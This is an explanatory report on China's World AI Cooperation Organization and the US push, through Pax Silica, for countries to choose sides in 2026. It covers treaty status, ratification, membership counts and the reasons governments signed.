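# China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the US push for countries to choose sides, 2026

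## Background: two groupings and the events of summer 2026

In mid-August 2026, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body that China had founded in Shanghai a month earlier, reached 38 signatories. At the same time, the US State Department was drafting a letter to tell 35 partner governments that a country could not belong to both Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on AI supply chains, and a competing initiative. The draft did not name China or WAICO. Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both groupings by then, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

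Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed WAICO in July 2025 at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025, and by August 2026 it had 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea, Australia and the European Union. The launch date and the count come from a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, attached to Wang and Shen's *外交部：中方坚决反对在人工智能问题上搞选边站队、阵营对抗* (2026).

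Pax Silica held its second summit in Washington in late June 2026. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, announced nine new parties there on 25 June, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). A day later, MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reported ten new parties that week. The State Department also published a separate text that week, the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership (AI Opportunity Statement). The draft letter is addressed to the statement's 35 signatories, some of which are outside Pax Silica.

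China's signing ceremony followed three weeks later, on the eve of the 2026 conference. The host, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 29 countries as founding members and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, among the guests in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites the South China Morning Post for the figure of 38.

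| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June | 35 signatories issue the AI Opportunity Statement; Kazakhstan joins Pax Silica |
| 16 July | 29 countries sign the agreement that creates WAICO |
| 30–31 July | Eight more countries sign |
| 14 August | Reuters reports the draft letter |
| Mid-August | The count of WAICO signatories reaches 38 |
| 19 August | China's foreign ministry objects to forming camps on AI |
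| 6 November | China's legislature ratifies the WAICO agreement |

On 19 August, a journalist asked Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, about the Reuters report. Lin replied that every country may choose its own partners and called for respect for "digital sovereignty", which in Chinese usage means each state's right to choose and control its own digital technology and rules. As Stanciuc noted, China had organized a position paper around this idea and taken the paper to a UN meeting in New York in July.

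### Chips, models and minerals

A country's use of AI depends on chips, data centres, models, software and technical standards, which officials collectively call a technology ecosystem. Few countries can supply all of it. Whoever controls a part that others cannot easily replace has bargaining power, though it works differently for each part.

An AI chip performs a huge number of simple calculations at once, which both training and running a model require. American companies, Nvidia above all, design the most capable ones, and factories in Taiwan make most of them. A country with no supply of its own has to buy chips or rent time on somebody else's. The United States restricts access mainly through export controls, which are government rules that forbid selling certain technology abroad or require a licence to do so. It has used them since 2022 to keep its best AI chips from Chinese buyers.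 Those buyers can still get access if a company in a third country resells the chips or rents out a data centre full of them. The chip supply chain also runs through several countries, so the United States cannot cut it off alone. This partly explains why American officials want a coalition. Reuters listed export controls and joint projects among the things Pax Silica is supposed to encourage in its members.

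Training an AI model produces a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and anyone who has them can run the model. The developer of a closed (or proprietary) model keeps the weights and lets customers use the model over the internet, so their access depends on the developer, which in turn answers to a government. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an export control directive that required Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to seek government permission, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) linked the directive to new European talk of digital sovereignty, a phrase China also uses. The same article cites Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates who was in Washington for the Pax Silica event. He described his country's goal as "strategic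 autonomy" reached through work with trusted partners.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download the model, modify it and run it on their own machines, and nobody can switch that copy off from abroad. Chinese companies have done especially well with this approach. Alibaba's AI had become the world's most downloaded, according to Fortune's *The US government wants allies to pick a side* (2026).

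The Semafor opinion piece *China’s maritime playbook for AI* argues that China aims to gain influence by supplying free, open models to emerging economies so that they become locked into Chinese technology and industry. This is plausible, since a ministry that has built its services on one family of models and trained its staff on them will want the next version too. But free models are also the easiest part of an ecosystem to replace, because a user can download a competitor's, so the lock-in would have to come mostly from the rest of the ecosystem.

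China's government could also restrict the supply. Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download the companies' model weights, according to a Financial Times report cited in Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). A limit would cut foreign users off from newer models, though it would not affect copies already abroad. Losing access to newer models matters a good deal because models fall behind within months.

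The 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement said they want to advance trusted models, both open and closed, so the contest is not between open models and closed ones.

China holds the stronger position in critical minerals, the raw materials, such as rare earths and gallium, that chips and other advanced technology need and few countries supply. Reuters reported that China has near-monopolies on several of these minerals and used them to retaliate in the tariff war that President Donald Trump began in 2025. Buyers cannot respond quickly because a new mine or refinery takes years to build. The United States has since looked for supplies at home and among its partners. Countries with large deposits, such as Kazakhstan, therefore matter to both sides largely regardless of how much AI they use.

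### What a signature commits a country to

WAICO is based on a treaty, and Pax Silica on a declaration. This difference is easy to miss in news reports, which use the word "join" for both.

A treaty binds states under international law, and joining one usually takes two steps. First, a minister or ambassador signs it, which shows that the government accepts the text and intends to go further. The state then ratifies it, formally agreeing to be bound, in most countries after a vote in parliament. Between the two steps, a signatory has few obligations. Under the general law of treaties, it must not defeat the treaty's purpose, but it can end even that duty by making clear that it will not ratify.

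The treaty must also enter into force, which makes it legally binding on the states that have ratified it. Negotiators usually write a condition for this into the text. AZERTAC's *UN 'high seas' treaty clears ratification threshold* reports that the UN treaty on marine life in the high seas needed 60 ratifications, passed that number when Morocco and Sierra Leone ratified it in September 2025, and was due to take effect the following January.

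Ratification can come long after signing. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, has its own convention on AI. The European Union signed it in September 2024 and ratified it in May 2026, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Andorra, Georgia, Iceland and Israel signed on the same day as the European Union, but the database shows no ratification for any of them. Georgia has since signed the WAICO agreement as well, so a government can evidently sign more than one agreement on governing AI before it is bound by either.

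China completed the second step on 6 November 2026, when the standing committee of its legislature voted to ratify the WAICO agreement, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026) reports that three days later Guo Jiakun, another foreign ministry spokesperson, said China was the first country to ratify it. So the other 37 countries had signed but not ratified the agreement at that point, although Guo, like other Chinese officials, called all 38 "founding members". Guo also described WAICO as still in preparation. The number of signatories had not changed since mid-August.

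A declaration, by contrast, states what governments intend to do, and a government that later changes its mind breaks no law. Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Statement are both non-binding in this sense. The AI Opportunity Statement's official text, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, describes what the signatories "aim", "plan", "seek" and "endeavor" to do. They say they want lighter regulation, joint research and more private investment. The text does not forbid them to work with China or join another initiative.

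The demand for exclusive membership comes from the US side, whose documents have no legal force. WAICO is a treaty organization, but SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* describes it as open to any state. The United States can still put pressure on countries without a treaty. Reuters reports that Pax Silica members get access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects, and the United States could stop offering these to a country.

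Journalists often call one grouping or the other an "alliance", as the headlines of both Stanciuc and Axios do. In ordinary diplomatic language, an ally has promised to help in a war, and WAICO is not known to involve any such promise or any duty to stay out of other groupings. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists its functions as harmonizing technical standards, making systems work with one another and supporting open-source software. These functions may prove very important commercially, but they are far from a mutual defence pact, and Russia's and Brazil's signatures on the agreement are little evidence of how either would act in a crisis between China and the United States.

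### How good the evidence is

Almost everything public about the draft letter comes from one Reuters article. The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* dates the article to 14 August and names Michael Martina as its reporter. Reuters had seen one undated internal draft and spoken to one US official, who asked for anonymity because discussions were ongoing. Reuters could not establish when officials meant to send the letter or whether they would change it first. The State Department declined to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents".

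That is fairly good evidence that someone in the State Department wrote the text, but much weaker evidence of settled American policy, since departments draft many letters that they soften or never send. The accounts in Fortune, The Next Web and Global Times add no further evidence because they all repeat Reuters. Lin's reply of 19 August adds none either, because Lin was answering a question about a news report and did not claim that any government had received the letter.

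Fortune described the move as "explicitly designed" to starve China of chips, models and minerals, which is slightly stronger than the original Reuters report. Reuters described that aim in its own words, as what the United States hopes to achieve, and the passages it quoted from the draft contain nothing so explicit.

There are many documents about WAICO, but a large share of them come from the Chinese state or repeat what it has published. Fudan University's list of the July signatories links to a post on the Chinese platform WeChat. SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, cites six sources for its description of the organization: four WeChat posts, a Chinese foreign ministry page and a copy of the agreement on an independent website. SESEC's estimate that the members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population comes from a Chinese centre for scientific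 exchange.

How much this matters depends on the claim. The dates and signatures are fairly reliable, because a government wrongly listed as a founding member would have good reason to complain. Lin's remarks are also fairly reliable, because Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026) and Reuters' *China urges respect for digital sovereignty in AI race* (2026) agree on their substance. Guo's statement that the international community responded actively to WAICO is less well supported. The 38 signatures support it to some extent, but they come from governments that chose to sign, so they are not evidence of how other governments viewed the invitation.

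## How China's organization is set up

China turned WAICO from a proposal into a signed treaty in ten days less than a year. Premier Li Qiang proposed it on 26 July 2025 in a speech opening that year's World AI Conference before more than 1,000 people, according to *Premier Li Qiang* (2025), a report by China's state broadcaster CGTN. Its forerunner was the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that China issued in 2023. SESEC traces two of WAICO's ideas to that statement: national sovereignty in the use of AI, and AI as a public good that countries develop under the UN so that poorer ones can catch up.

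Xi Jinping, China's president, promoted the plan at the APEC leaders' meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 1 November 2025. APEC is a forum of 21 Pacific economies, including the United States. *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a set of expert comments from the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, credits Xi with the proposal, but Li had made it three months earlier.

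On 17 June 2026, Chinese officials presented a white paper on global governance. China was by then stepping up preparations for the organization and welcomed all parties to join, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). CGTN (2026) described the project as a response to the Global South (loosely, the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America), which wanted to narrow the gap in digital technology and AI.

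Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, signed the agreement for China a month later, and Xi told the conference that followed that WAICO had come into being. This was true politically, but legally WAICO was still a text with 29 signatures and no ratifications.

### What the agreement provides

The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organization, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It is therefore not a UN agency or under the UN's authority, although the agreement invokes the purposes of the UN Charter and Guterres attended the signing.

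Its stated aim is to promote cooperation on AI and steer its development in a beneficial, safe and fair direction. SESEC also lists more specific aims: respect for national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity", a smaller gap between rich and poor countries, and an open and non-discriminatory environment for AI development. Chinese officials often call American export controls discriminatory, so the last aim is probably partly a complaint about the controls on chips.

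WAICO also uses the word "governance" in an unusual way. In Europe and the United States, it mostly refers to limits on what developers and users of AI may do. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, points out that WAICO presents safety and governance largely as a matter of distributing AI capabilities to states that lack them. A government that signs for this reason is mostly asking for access to the technology and may have no strong views on how to regulate it.

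SESEC, whose sources include the copy of the agreement at the Digital Watch Observatory, a website on digital policy, gives a fuller summary of the organization's structure than the ministry does:

| Subject | Provision |
|---|---|
| Membership | Open to any state |
| Council | Takes the organization's decisions |
| Secretariat | Carries out the Council's decisions |
| Observers | The Council may admit any non-member state or intergovernmental organization |
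| Working groups and other subsidiary bodies | The Council may set them up as needed |
| Headquarters | Shanghai |

The agreement evidently stayed open for signature after the July ceremony. *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), the official account of 31 July from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes representatives of five more countries signing it, among them a minister from Togo and the Vietnamese embassy's chargé d'affaires. Those countries still have to complete the same second step as the original 29. SESEC includes the five among eight countries that were soon "acceding" to the agreement, but that word is too strong, because in treaty law it would mean that they had joined in a single step, without signing first.

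Observer status could matter to governments that want to take part without provoking the United States. Observers can usually attend meetings and follow the work, but have no vote. The United States could also become an observer if the Council agreed. SESEC's description of observers does not mention companies, universities or campaign groups, although companies build nearly all the leading AI models. The working groups might still bring in outside experts. SESEC calls WAICO a counterpart for developing countries to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, a group linked to the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. That partnership gave experts from business, universities and civil society a formal role from the start.

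The Council has most of the power in this design, but SESEC's summary does not cover who sits on it or how it votes. If each member had one vote, smaller states could together outvote China. If the Council worked by consensus, any member, including China, could block a decision. Votes could also depend on how much money each member contributes, as they do at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded and hosts in Beijing. China holds a little over a quarter of the votes there, so it can veto the most important decisions, which need three quarters.

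The summaries from SESEC and the ministry also leave out the budget, members' duties, withdrawal rules and the number of ratifications needed for the agreement to take effect, though the full text may well cover all of these. Blablová wrote in early August that little was known about how the organization would work or who would fund it. The budget may matter as much as the voting rule, because a secretariat that gets most of its money from one government will find it hard to act against that government's wishes.

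The rules on withdrawal matter most to a country that the United States is pressing to leave. A country that has only signed the treaty can leave freely, but once the treaty binds it, it has to follow the withdrawal clause. If a treaty has no such clause, the general law of treaties allows a country to leave only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. The country must also give at least twelve months' notice.

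### The three work priorities

SESEC lists three priorities for WAICO's work: capacity building, matching supply with demand, and support for the UN.

Capacity building means helping a country use and develop AI with its own people. SESEC lists policy exchanges, technical cooperation, staff training and joint research as the methods. According to Blablová, Xi has already announced activities of this kind, including training and seminars for developing countries, cooperation centres with other regions and an AI weather-warning system. China is offering all of these itself, so it can begin them before WAICO has a working Council.

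Matching supply with demand is closer to commerce. SESEC describes a platform that would advance "AI+" projects suited to each country's conditions. "AI+" is China's name for its domestic effort to use AI in sectors such as manufacturing, farming and health care. For example, a health ministry might ask for software that reads X-rays in rural clinics, and the organization could connect it with a company that has a suitable model and with engineers who can install it. The platform would also encourage members to build open-source software together.

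SESEC notes that most member states have limited technological capabilities, so China would probably be the main supplier and the other members mostly customers. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis who also contributed to the CEIAS collection, argues that developers of open-weight models cannot charge much for them and that fierce competition among Chinese developers keeps reducing their margins. A platform that brings these companies foreign governments as customers could help them sell what still earns money, such as computing capacity, installation and support.

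The UN priority is the vaguest. SESEC says WAICO is meant to help carry out the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology and AI that UN members adopted in 2024, and the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030 on poverty, health and other matters. It is also meant to promote a fairer system of global AI governance. Training officials in poorer countries would serve the compact, in which UN members called for more capacity building. The wording would also cover a group of states agreeing on its positions before UN negotiations, although SESEC does not mention such a role in its summary.

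### Ratification and operating status

China ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026 without conditions, as one would expect from the country that proposed the organization. Xinhua published the legislature's decision in full. Its operative part is one sentence long and contains no reservation, which is a statement that excludes or changes the effect of particular provisions for the state making it.

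According to Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026), spokesperson Guo Jiakun said three days later that China would push for WAICO to begin operating as a body in its own right, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South.

Russia followed within two weeks. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed a government resolution accepting the agreement, as the Russian state news outlet Vesti reported on 18 November in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026) uses "approved" in its headline, but the resolution it quotes uses "accept". In treaty law, acceptance has the same effect as ratification. Some states use it when their own law allows the cabinet to commit the country without a parliamentary vote.

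The resolution also requires Russia's foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government. This suggests China is the agreement's depositary, the government or organization that keeps the original text and receives each state's formal consent. A state's domestic decision normally takes effect internationally only once the depositary receives it. If China has this role, its foreign ministry will be the first to know when enough states have completed the process.

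The number of ratifications required varies among China-backed organizations. The International Organization for Mediation, based in Hong Kong, needed three, and its founding convention took effect in August 2025, three months after the signing. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank needed ten, from states that together held at least half of its initial capital, and its founding agreement took effect about six months after the signing. If WAICO's threshold is three, China and Russia have nearly reached it, but if it is ten or more, the organization may have to wait for several parliaments to ratify.

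China can still do a good deal before the treaty takes effect. Founding states often set up a preparatory committee to draft staff rules, propose a budget and look for a head, so that the organization can start work soon afterward. WAICO seems to be at this stage. SESEC wrote, when there were 37 signatories, that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance. In the November remarks reported by Yicai and Xinhua, Guo named no head and gave no budget.

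### Three views of its purpose

Since WAICO has barely begun, people disagree about what it is for. Some expect it to write rules for AI. Others see it as a new way to organize aid that China already gives, or as a group that will back China's positions at the UN.

According to Blablová, most commentators assume that WAICO will write rules. For example, a proposal on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog builds on China's July 2025 initiative and would model the organization on the International Atomic Energy Agency. That agency's inspectors visit nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Under the proposal, WAICO would harmonize safety standards, monitor whether members comply and help transfer technology between them.

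The organization that the 29 states signed up to looks much weaker. Its Council can take decisions, but SESEC's summary mentions no inspectors, compliance reports or power to impose rules on members. The way Russia accepted the agreement also suggests that the organization's powers are limited. Under Russia's 1995 law on treaties, parliament must ratify an agreement on an international organization if it transfers some of Russia's powers to the organization or makes the decisions of the organization's organs legally binding on Russia. Mishustin's government accepted the WAICO agreement by its own resolution, so its lawyers presumably found that the agreement does neither. This evidence is indirect, but the government has read the full text and has a strong interest in whether the agreement binds Russia.

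An organization can also shape rules without any power to impose them. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free expression campaign group, argues in the CEIAS collection that institutions do this by training officials, coordinating research and bringing governments together, because their ways of working gradually become accepted practice. Members could learn China's approach at WAICO and then promote it in more influential forums, so WAICO would not have to replace any existing forum to have this effect.

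Chinese norms are most likely to spread through technical standards. RCC lists harmonizing standards among WAICO's functions, although it is not one of the three work priorities that SESEC lists. A ministry that already runs Chinese systems will probably ask for compatible products when it next invites bids, which would make a Chinese standard a local requirement without a vote. Blablová similarly thinks norms may spread more through infrastructure and models than through documents. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will produce real pluralism or, in practice, the adoption of Chinese-led standards.

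The same process could improve safety. Blablová cites studies in which users could bypass the safeguards of some leading Chinese models more easily than those of comparable Western ones. If WAICO led Chinese developers to test their models more rigorously, every country that uses those models would benefit. The Council could set up a working group for this. However, SESEC's list of priorities includes no testing programme, and a platform meant to find customers for AI has some reason not to publicize the products' faults.

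Blablová also suggests that WAICO may give China "a standing constituency for its UN positions". States with similar interests often meet before a UN negotiation to agree on a common position, and WAICO's priority on global governance gives it an obvious reason to host such meetings. Each country has one vote in the General Assembly, so small members would count as much as large ones.

The 38 signatories make up only about a fifth of the UN's 193 members. Many of them already coordinate through the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that often negotiates alongside China. WAICO would add Russia and a secretariat that works only on AI, which could help small delegations that have no AI specialists. But signing a cooperation agreement is weak evidence of how a country will vote. Kazakhstan, for example, also belongs to Pax Silica, so it would have good reason to avoid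 a common front against the United States.

Blablová puts the third view first. She writes that, on present evidence, WAICO is mostly an "institutionalized container" for AI projects that China already runs with individual countries, especially in the Global South. She adds that its vagueness is consistent with how China has announced other initiatives in recent years.

This view fits the public evidence best. Capacity building and the matching platform are both meant to deliver training and technology, and Guo stressed practical cooperation in November. Several governments also sent ministers who run digital services. Togo sent its minister for public service efficiency and digital transformation. Brazil's management and public-service innovation minister, Esther Dweck, attended the July ceremony, according to a photo caption in Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação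 de Organização Mundial* (2026). A government would more obviously send such ministers to get help with AI than to negotiate limits on it. Other countries sent foreign ministers, so the pattern is far from uniform.

The container view does not explain why China wanted a treaty. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, under which China has financed and built infrastructure abroad since 2013. China has run that programme mostly through agreements with individual countries, without a founding treaty or a council of members, and could have offered AI training the same way. A treaty organization takes more work to set up and gives the other members at least a formal say, but it also gives China a permanent secretariat in Shanghai and regular meetings where it can later raise standards or UN business, even if the first years are mostly training courses.

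## Who joined WAICO, and what they were offered

No government had formally announced it would join WAICO before the ceremony on 16 July 2026, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Twenty-nine countries signed that day, including six of the world's ten most populous: China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, Russia and Ethiopia. Eight more signed two weeks later. The names below come from SESEC and the later dates from Fudan University.

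| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed later |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam (31 July) |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo (31 July) |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica (30 July) |
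| Europe, including Russia | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia (31 July) |

SESEC and AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) differ only in how they classify Russia. SESEC counts it as Asian, which gives 13 Asian countries among the first 29, while AsiaOne lists it separately and counts 12.

Among the first signatories, deputy prime ministers signed for Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In the second round, ministers signed for Brunei and Togo, but ambassadors to China signed for Iran, Sudan, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica, and a chargé d'affaires signed for Vietnam. Little can be inferred from Vietnam's choice, since a chargé runs an embassy whenever the ambassador is away or the post is vacant, and the signature counts the same.

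### Why the totals differ

Reports from July give 29 members because they count only the countries that signed at the ceremony. SESEC's total of 37 also includes those that signed on 30 and 31 July. Stanciuc reported 38 members by 19 August, so one more country probably signed earlier that month. It is unclear which one, because SESEC's list stops at 37 and Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry gave only the total in November. Any country missing from the table could, in principle, be the 38th.

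An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, still spoke of 38 "founding members" on 3 November, according to IT之家's *我国正推动世界人工智能合作组织实体化运行进程，已有 38 国作为创始成员国加入* (2026), and Guo used the phrase six days later. In July the ministry had called the 29 countries at the ceremony founding members, so a country evidently did not have to sign that day to count as a founder.

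One possible explanation is that WAICO set a deadline for joining as a founder. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank closed its list of founders at 57 countries in 2015 and has since admitted dozens of ordinary members. If WAICO worked the same way, officials would keep quoting the number of founders and count later members separately. Eight signatures in two days at the end of July look a bit like a rush to meet a deadline, but a deadline of 31 July would have shut out a country that signed in August.

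It seems more likely that China counts as a founder every country that signs before the organization starts work, and that no new country had signed. Guo invited more countries to join on 9 November and had good reason to mention any that already had. The unchanged total also suggests that no country had left.

Countries have joined more slowly than China seems to have wanted. Chatham House reported in August that Beijing planned to expand the membership vastly, mostly within the Global South. Its source was a private conversation with one Chinese official, who may have been expressing a hope rather than a plan. Some governments also need months to get a treaty through their cabinets, so a three-month pause doesn't show that interest has run out.

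### Do the members hold nearly half the world?

The China Centre for International Science and Technology Exchange estimated that 37 members cover nearly half of the world's population and territory. The UN's population estimates for 2025 and standard figures for surface area make it possible to check this:

| Signatories | Population (millions) | Area (million km²) |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1,416 | 9.6 |
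| Other Asian countries (14) | 934 | 9.9 |
| Africa (13) | 552 | 10.8 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean (5) | 259 | 9.7 |
| Russia | 144 | 17.1 |
| Other European countries (3) | 20 | 0.4 |
| **Total (37)** | **3,325** | **57.5** |
| World | 8,232 | 136 (without Antarctica) |
| Signatories' share | 40% | 42% |

So the claim is too high on both counts, and two fifths would be accurate. The missing 38th country is very unlikely to close the gap, because reaching even 45% of the world's population would take another 380 million people, and India is the only country outside the 37 with that many.

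China accounts for 43% of the members' combined population. The other 36 countries have about 1.9 billion people, or 23% of the world's total. Russia accounts for 30% of the members' territory, compared with China's 17%. The countries that signed in the second round added about 330 million people, most of them in Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Sudan.

Population is a poor measure of influence in AI. A larger population means more potential users and perhaps a stronger claim to speak for humanity, but Ethiopia's 135 million people have far less computing power than Singapore's six million.

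### What China offered

The most concrete promise in Xi Jinping's speech on 17 July was that China would provide 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026).

That is 1,000 places a year. If China reserved them all for the other 37 signatories, each would get about 27. If it spread them over the more than 130 developing countries in the Group of 77, each would get seven or eight. Twenty-seven trained officials a year could make a real difference to a government the size of Lesotho's, which might have only a handful of people working on AI, but they would have little effect in Indonesia, which has 286 million people.

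Countries may not need to sign the WAICO agreement to get a training place. Chatham House reports that China plans to provide the training through cooperation centres in groupings that it leads or in which it is a key member. It names four: ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries; the African Union; the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security and economic group of mostly Asian states; and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. Of the 37 named signatories, 30 already belong to at least one of these. The exceptions are Oman, Serbia, Georgia, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela and Dominica, which might gain access through WAICO that they did not have before. India belongs to two of the four groupings, and Singapore and Thailand to one each, but none of the three has signed. They could still send officials to the courses if the centres accept trainees from all members of these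 groupings.

Open-weight models are also available to non-members, but they can be hard to run. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released its Kimi K3 model just before the conference, and Chatham House gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the model would take up 1.4 terabytes, the memory of about ten Nvidia H200 chips, not counting the space needed for users' text. Many ministries in member states have no such hardware. They would gain more from a partner that hosts the model for them or helps them choose a smaller one, and WAICO's matching platform could in theory find them one.

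The AI weather-warning system that Xi announced could be the most useful offer for a country with frequent cyclones, such as Mozambique. But a forecast saves lives only if it reaches people in time, so the benefit would depend on local weather stations, phone coverage and emergency services as much as on the AI.

WAICO was still in preparation in early November, so it could not yet deliver any of this. Guo gave no number of people trained or projects begun. China may well have run courses in the meantime through its own ministries or the regional groupings.

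Companies and officials signed agreements for 32 AI projects worth more than 40.9 billion yuan (about $6 billion) at the closing ceremony of that week's conference in Shanghai, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). All of the projects are in Shanghai, and the agreements were separate from what WAICO members were offered.

### Why governments signed

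China's official accounts of the signings list the people who signed but not their governments' reasons, so outsiders have to infer most of the motives.

Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, Kazakhstan's president, came closest to a public explanation. He said WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), by China's state news agency, Xinhua. He was speaking as China's guest, and his praise doesn't explain what Kazakhstan expects to get.

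Guterres gave smaller states a better argument for joining. He told the same audience that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table". He also called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative. A government that wanted to sign could cite these remarks and present its decision as support for international cooperation, without mentioning the US-China rivalry. A seat on any council that discusses AI has some value for a country like Zambia or Laos, which has no hope of building a leading model, and joining WAICO seems to have cost little beyond travel so far.

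An Asian diplomat said that China had made inroads in Southeast Asia through AI training, according to a Reuters report quoted by The Next Web. The membership list is consistent with this, as seven of ASEAN's eleven members have signed (Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar and Vietnam). The diplomat also said that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries", and the word "portrays" suggests some doubt about that claim.

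Brazil's case looks more commercial. It signed while expanding its talks with China on cloud computing, semiconductors and critical minerals, according to Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026). Forum Macao promotes trade between China and Portuguese-speaking countries, so it has an interest in presenting these ties as close. Still, Brazil has large rare earth deposits and little chip industry, which gives its government good reason to keep talking to any potential investor.

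The choice of signatory is weaker evidence of why two other large members joined. Indonesia sent Airlangga Hartarto, its coordinating minister for economic affairs, which suggests an interest in investment and industry. Pakistan sent Ishaq Dar, its foreign minister and deputy prime minister. Pakistan is one of China's closest partners and buys most of its imported weapons there, so it would probably have signed almost any agreement of this kind.

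The reasons South Africa, Serbia, Georgia and Vietnam joined are harder to infer. All four trade heavily with China, but so do most of the countries that did not join.

### Who stayed out

The 37 names do not include the other four of the ten most populous countries (India, the United States, Nigeria and Bangladesh). Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and every member of the European Union are also absent. The absence of Egypt, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Thailand is more surprising, because all four have worked closely with China on technology or infrastructure.

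India is the most notable absence, as the only one of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization's ten full members in 2025 that has not signed. It has a long-running border dispute with China. It also hosted a global AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and wants to speak for developing countries on AI. Joining a rival's organization as one of dozens of members would not help it do that.

Some governments attended the high-level meeting on AI governance in Shanghai but did not sign. The municipal government counted representatives of about 80 countries and international organizations at the meeting, and 29 countries signed. The count doesn't separate countries from organizations, so the number of governments that attended without signing is uncertain.

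Governments don't have to explain why they stay out of a treaty, and one that says nothing may have refused, be cautious or just be slow with the paperwork. The United States did give its general position at a UN meeting on AI the week before the ceremony, arguing that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, according to The Next Web. That is an odd objection to WAICO, which has no known power to regulate, so rivalry with China is a better explanation for the US absence.

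For countries on good terms with both powers, waiting to join may have been sensible. They can download the models for free, the training may be open to them without joining, and China says it will welcome them later.

### How much a signature shows

All 37 named countries signed before Reuters reported the American draft letter on 14 August, so none was defying a demand it had read about in the news, though some may have heard about it privately. The total stopped rising in August. The letter may have deterred other countries, but the total would also have stopped rising if every government keen to join had done so by the end of July.

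Some signatories also risked much more than others. The United States already bars Russia, Cuba and Iran from buying advanced chips, so it has little left to withhold from them in this field. Malaysia has more to lose, because its fast-growing data centre industry runs largely on American chips. Its signature is therefore better evidence than theirs that a government valued the organization, or at least expected Washington not to mind.

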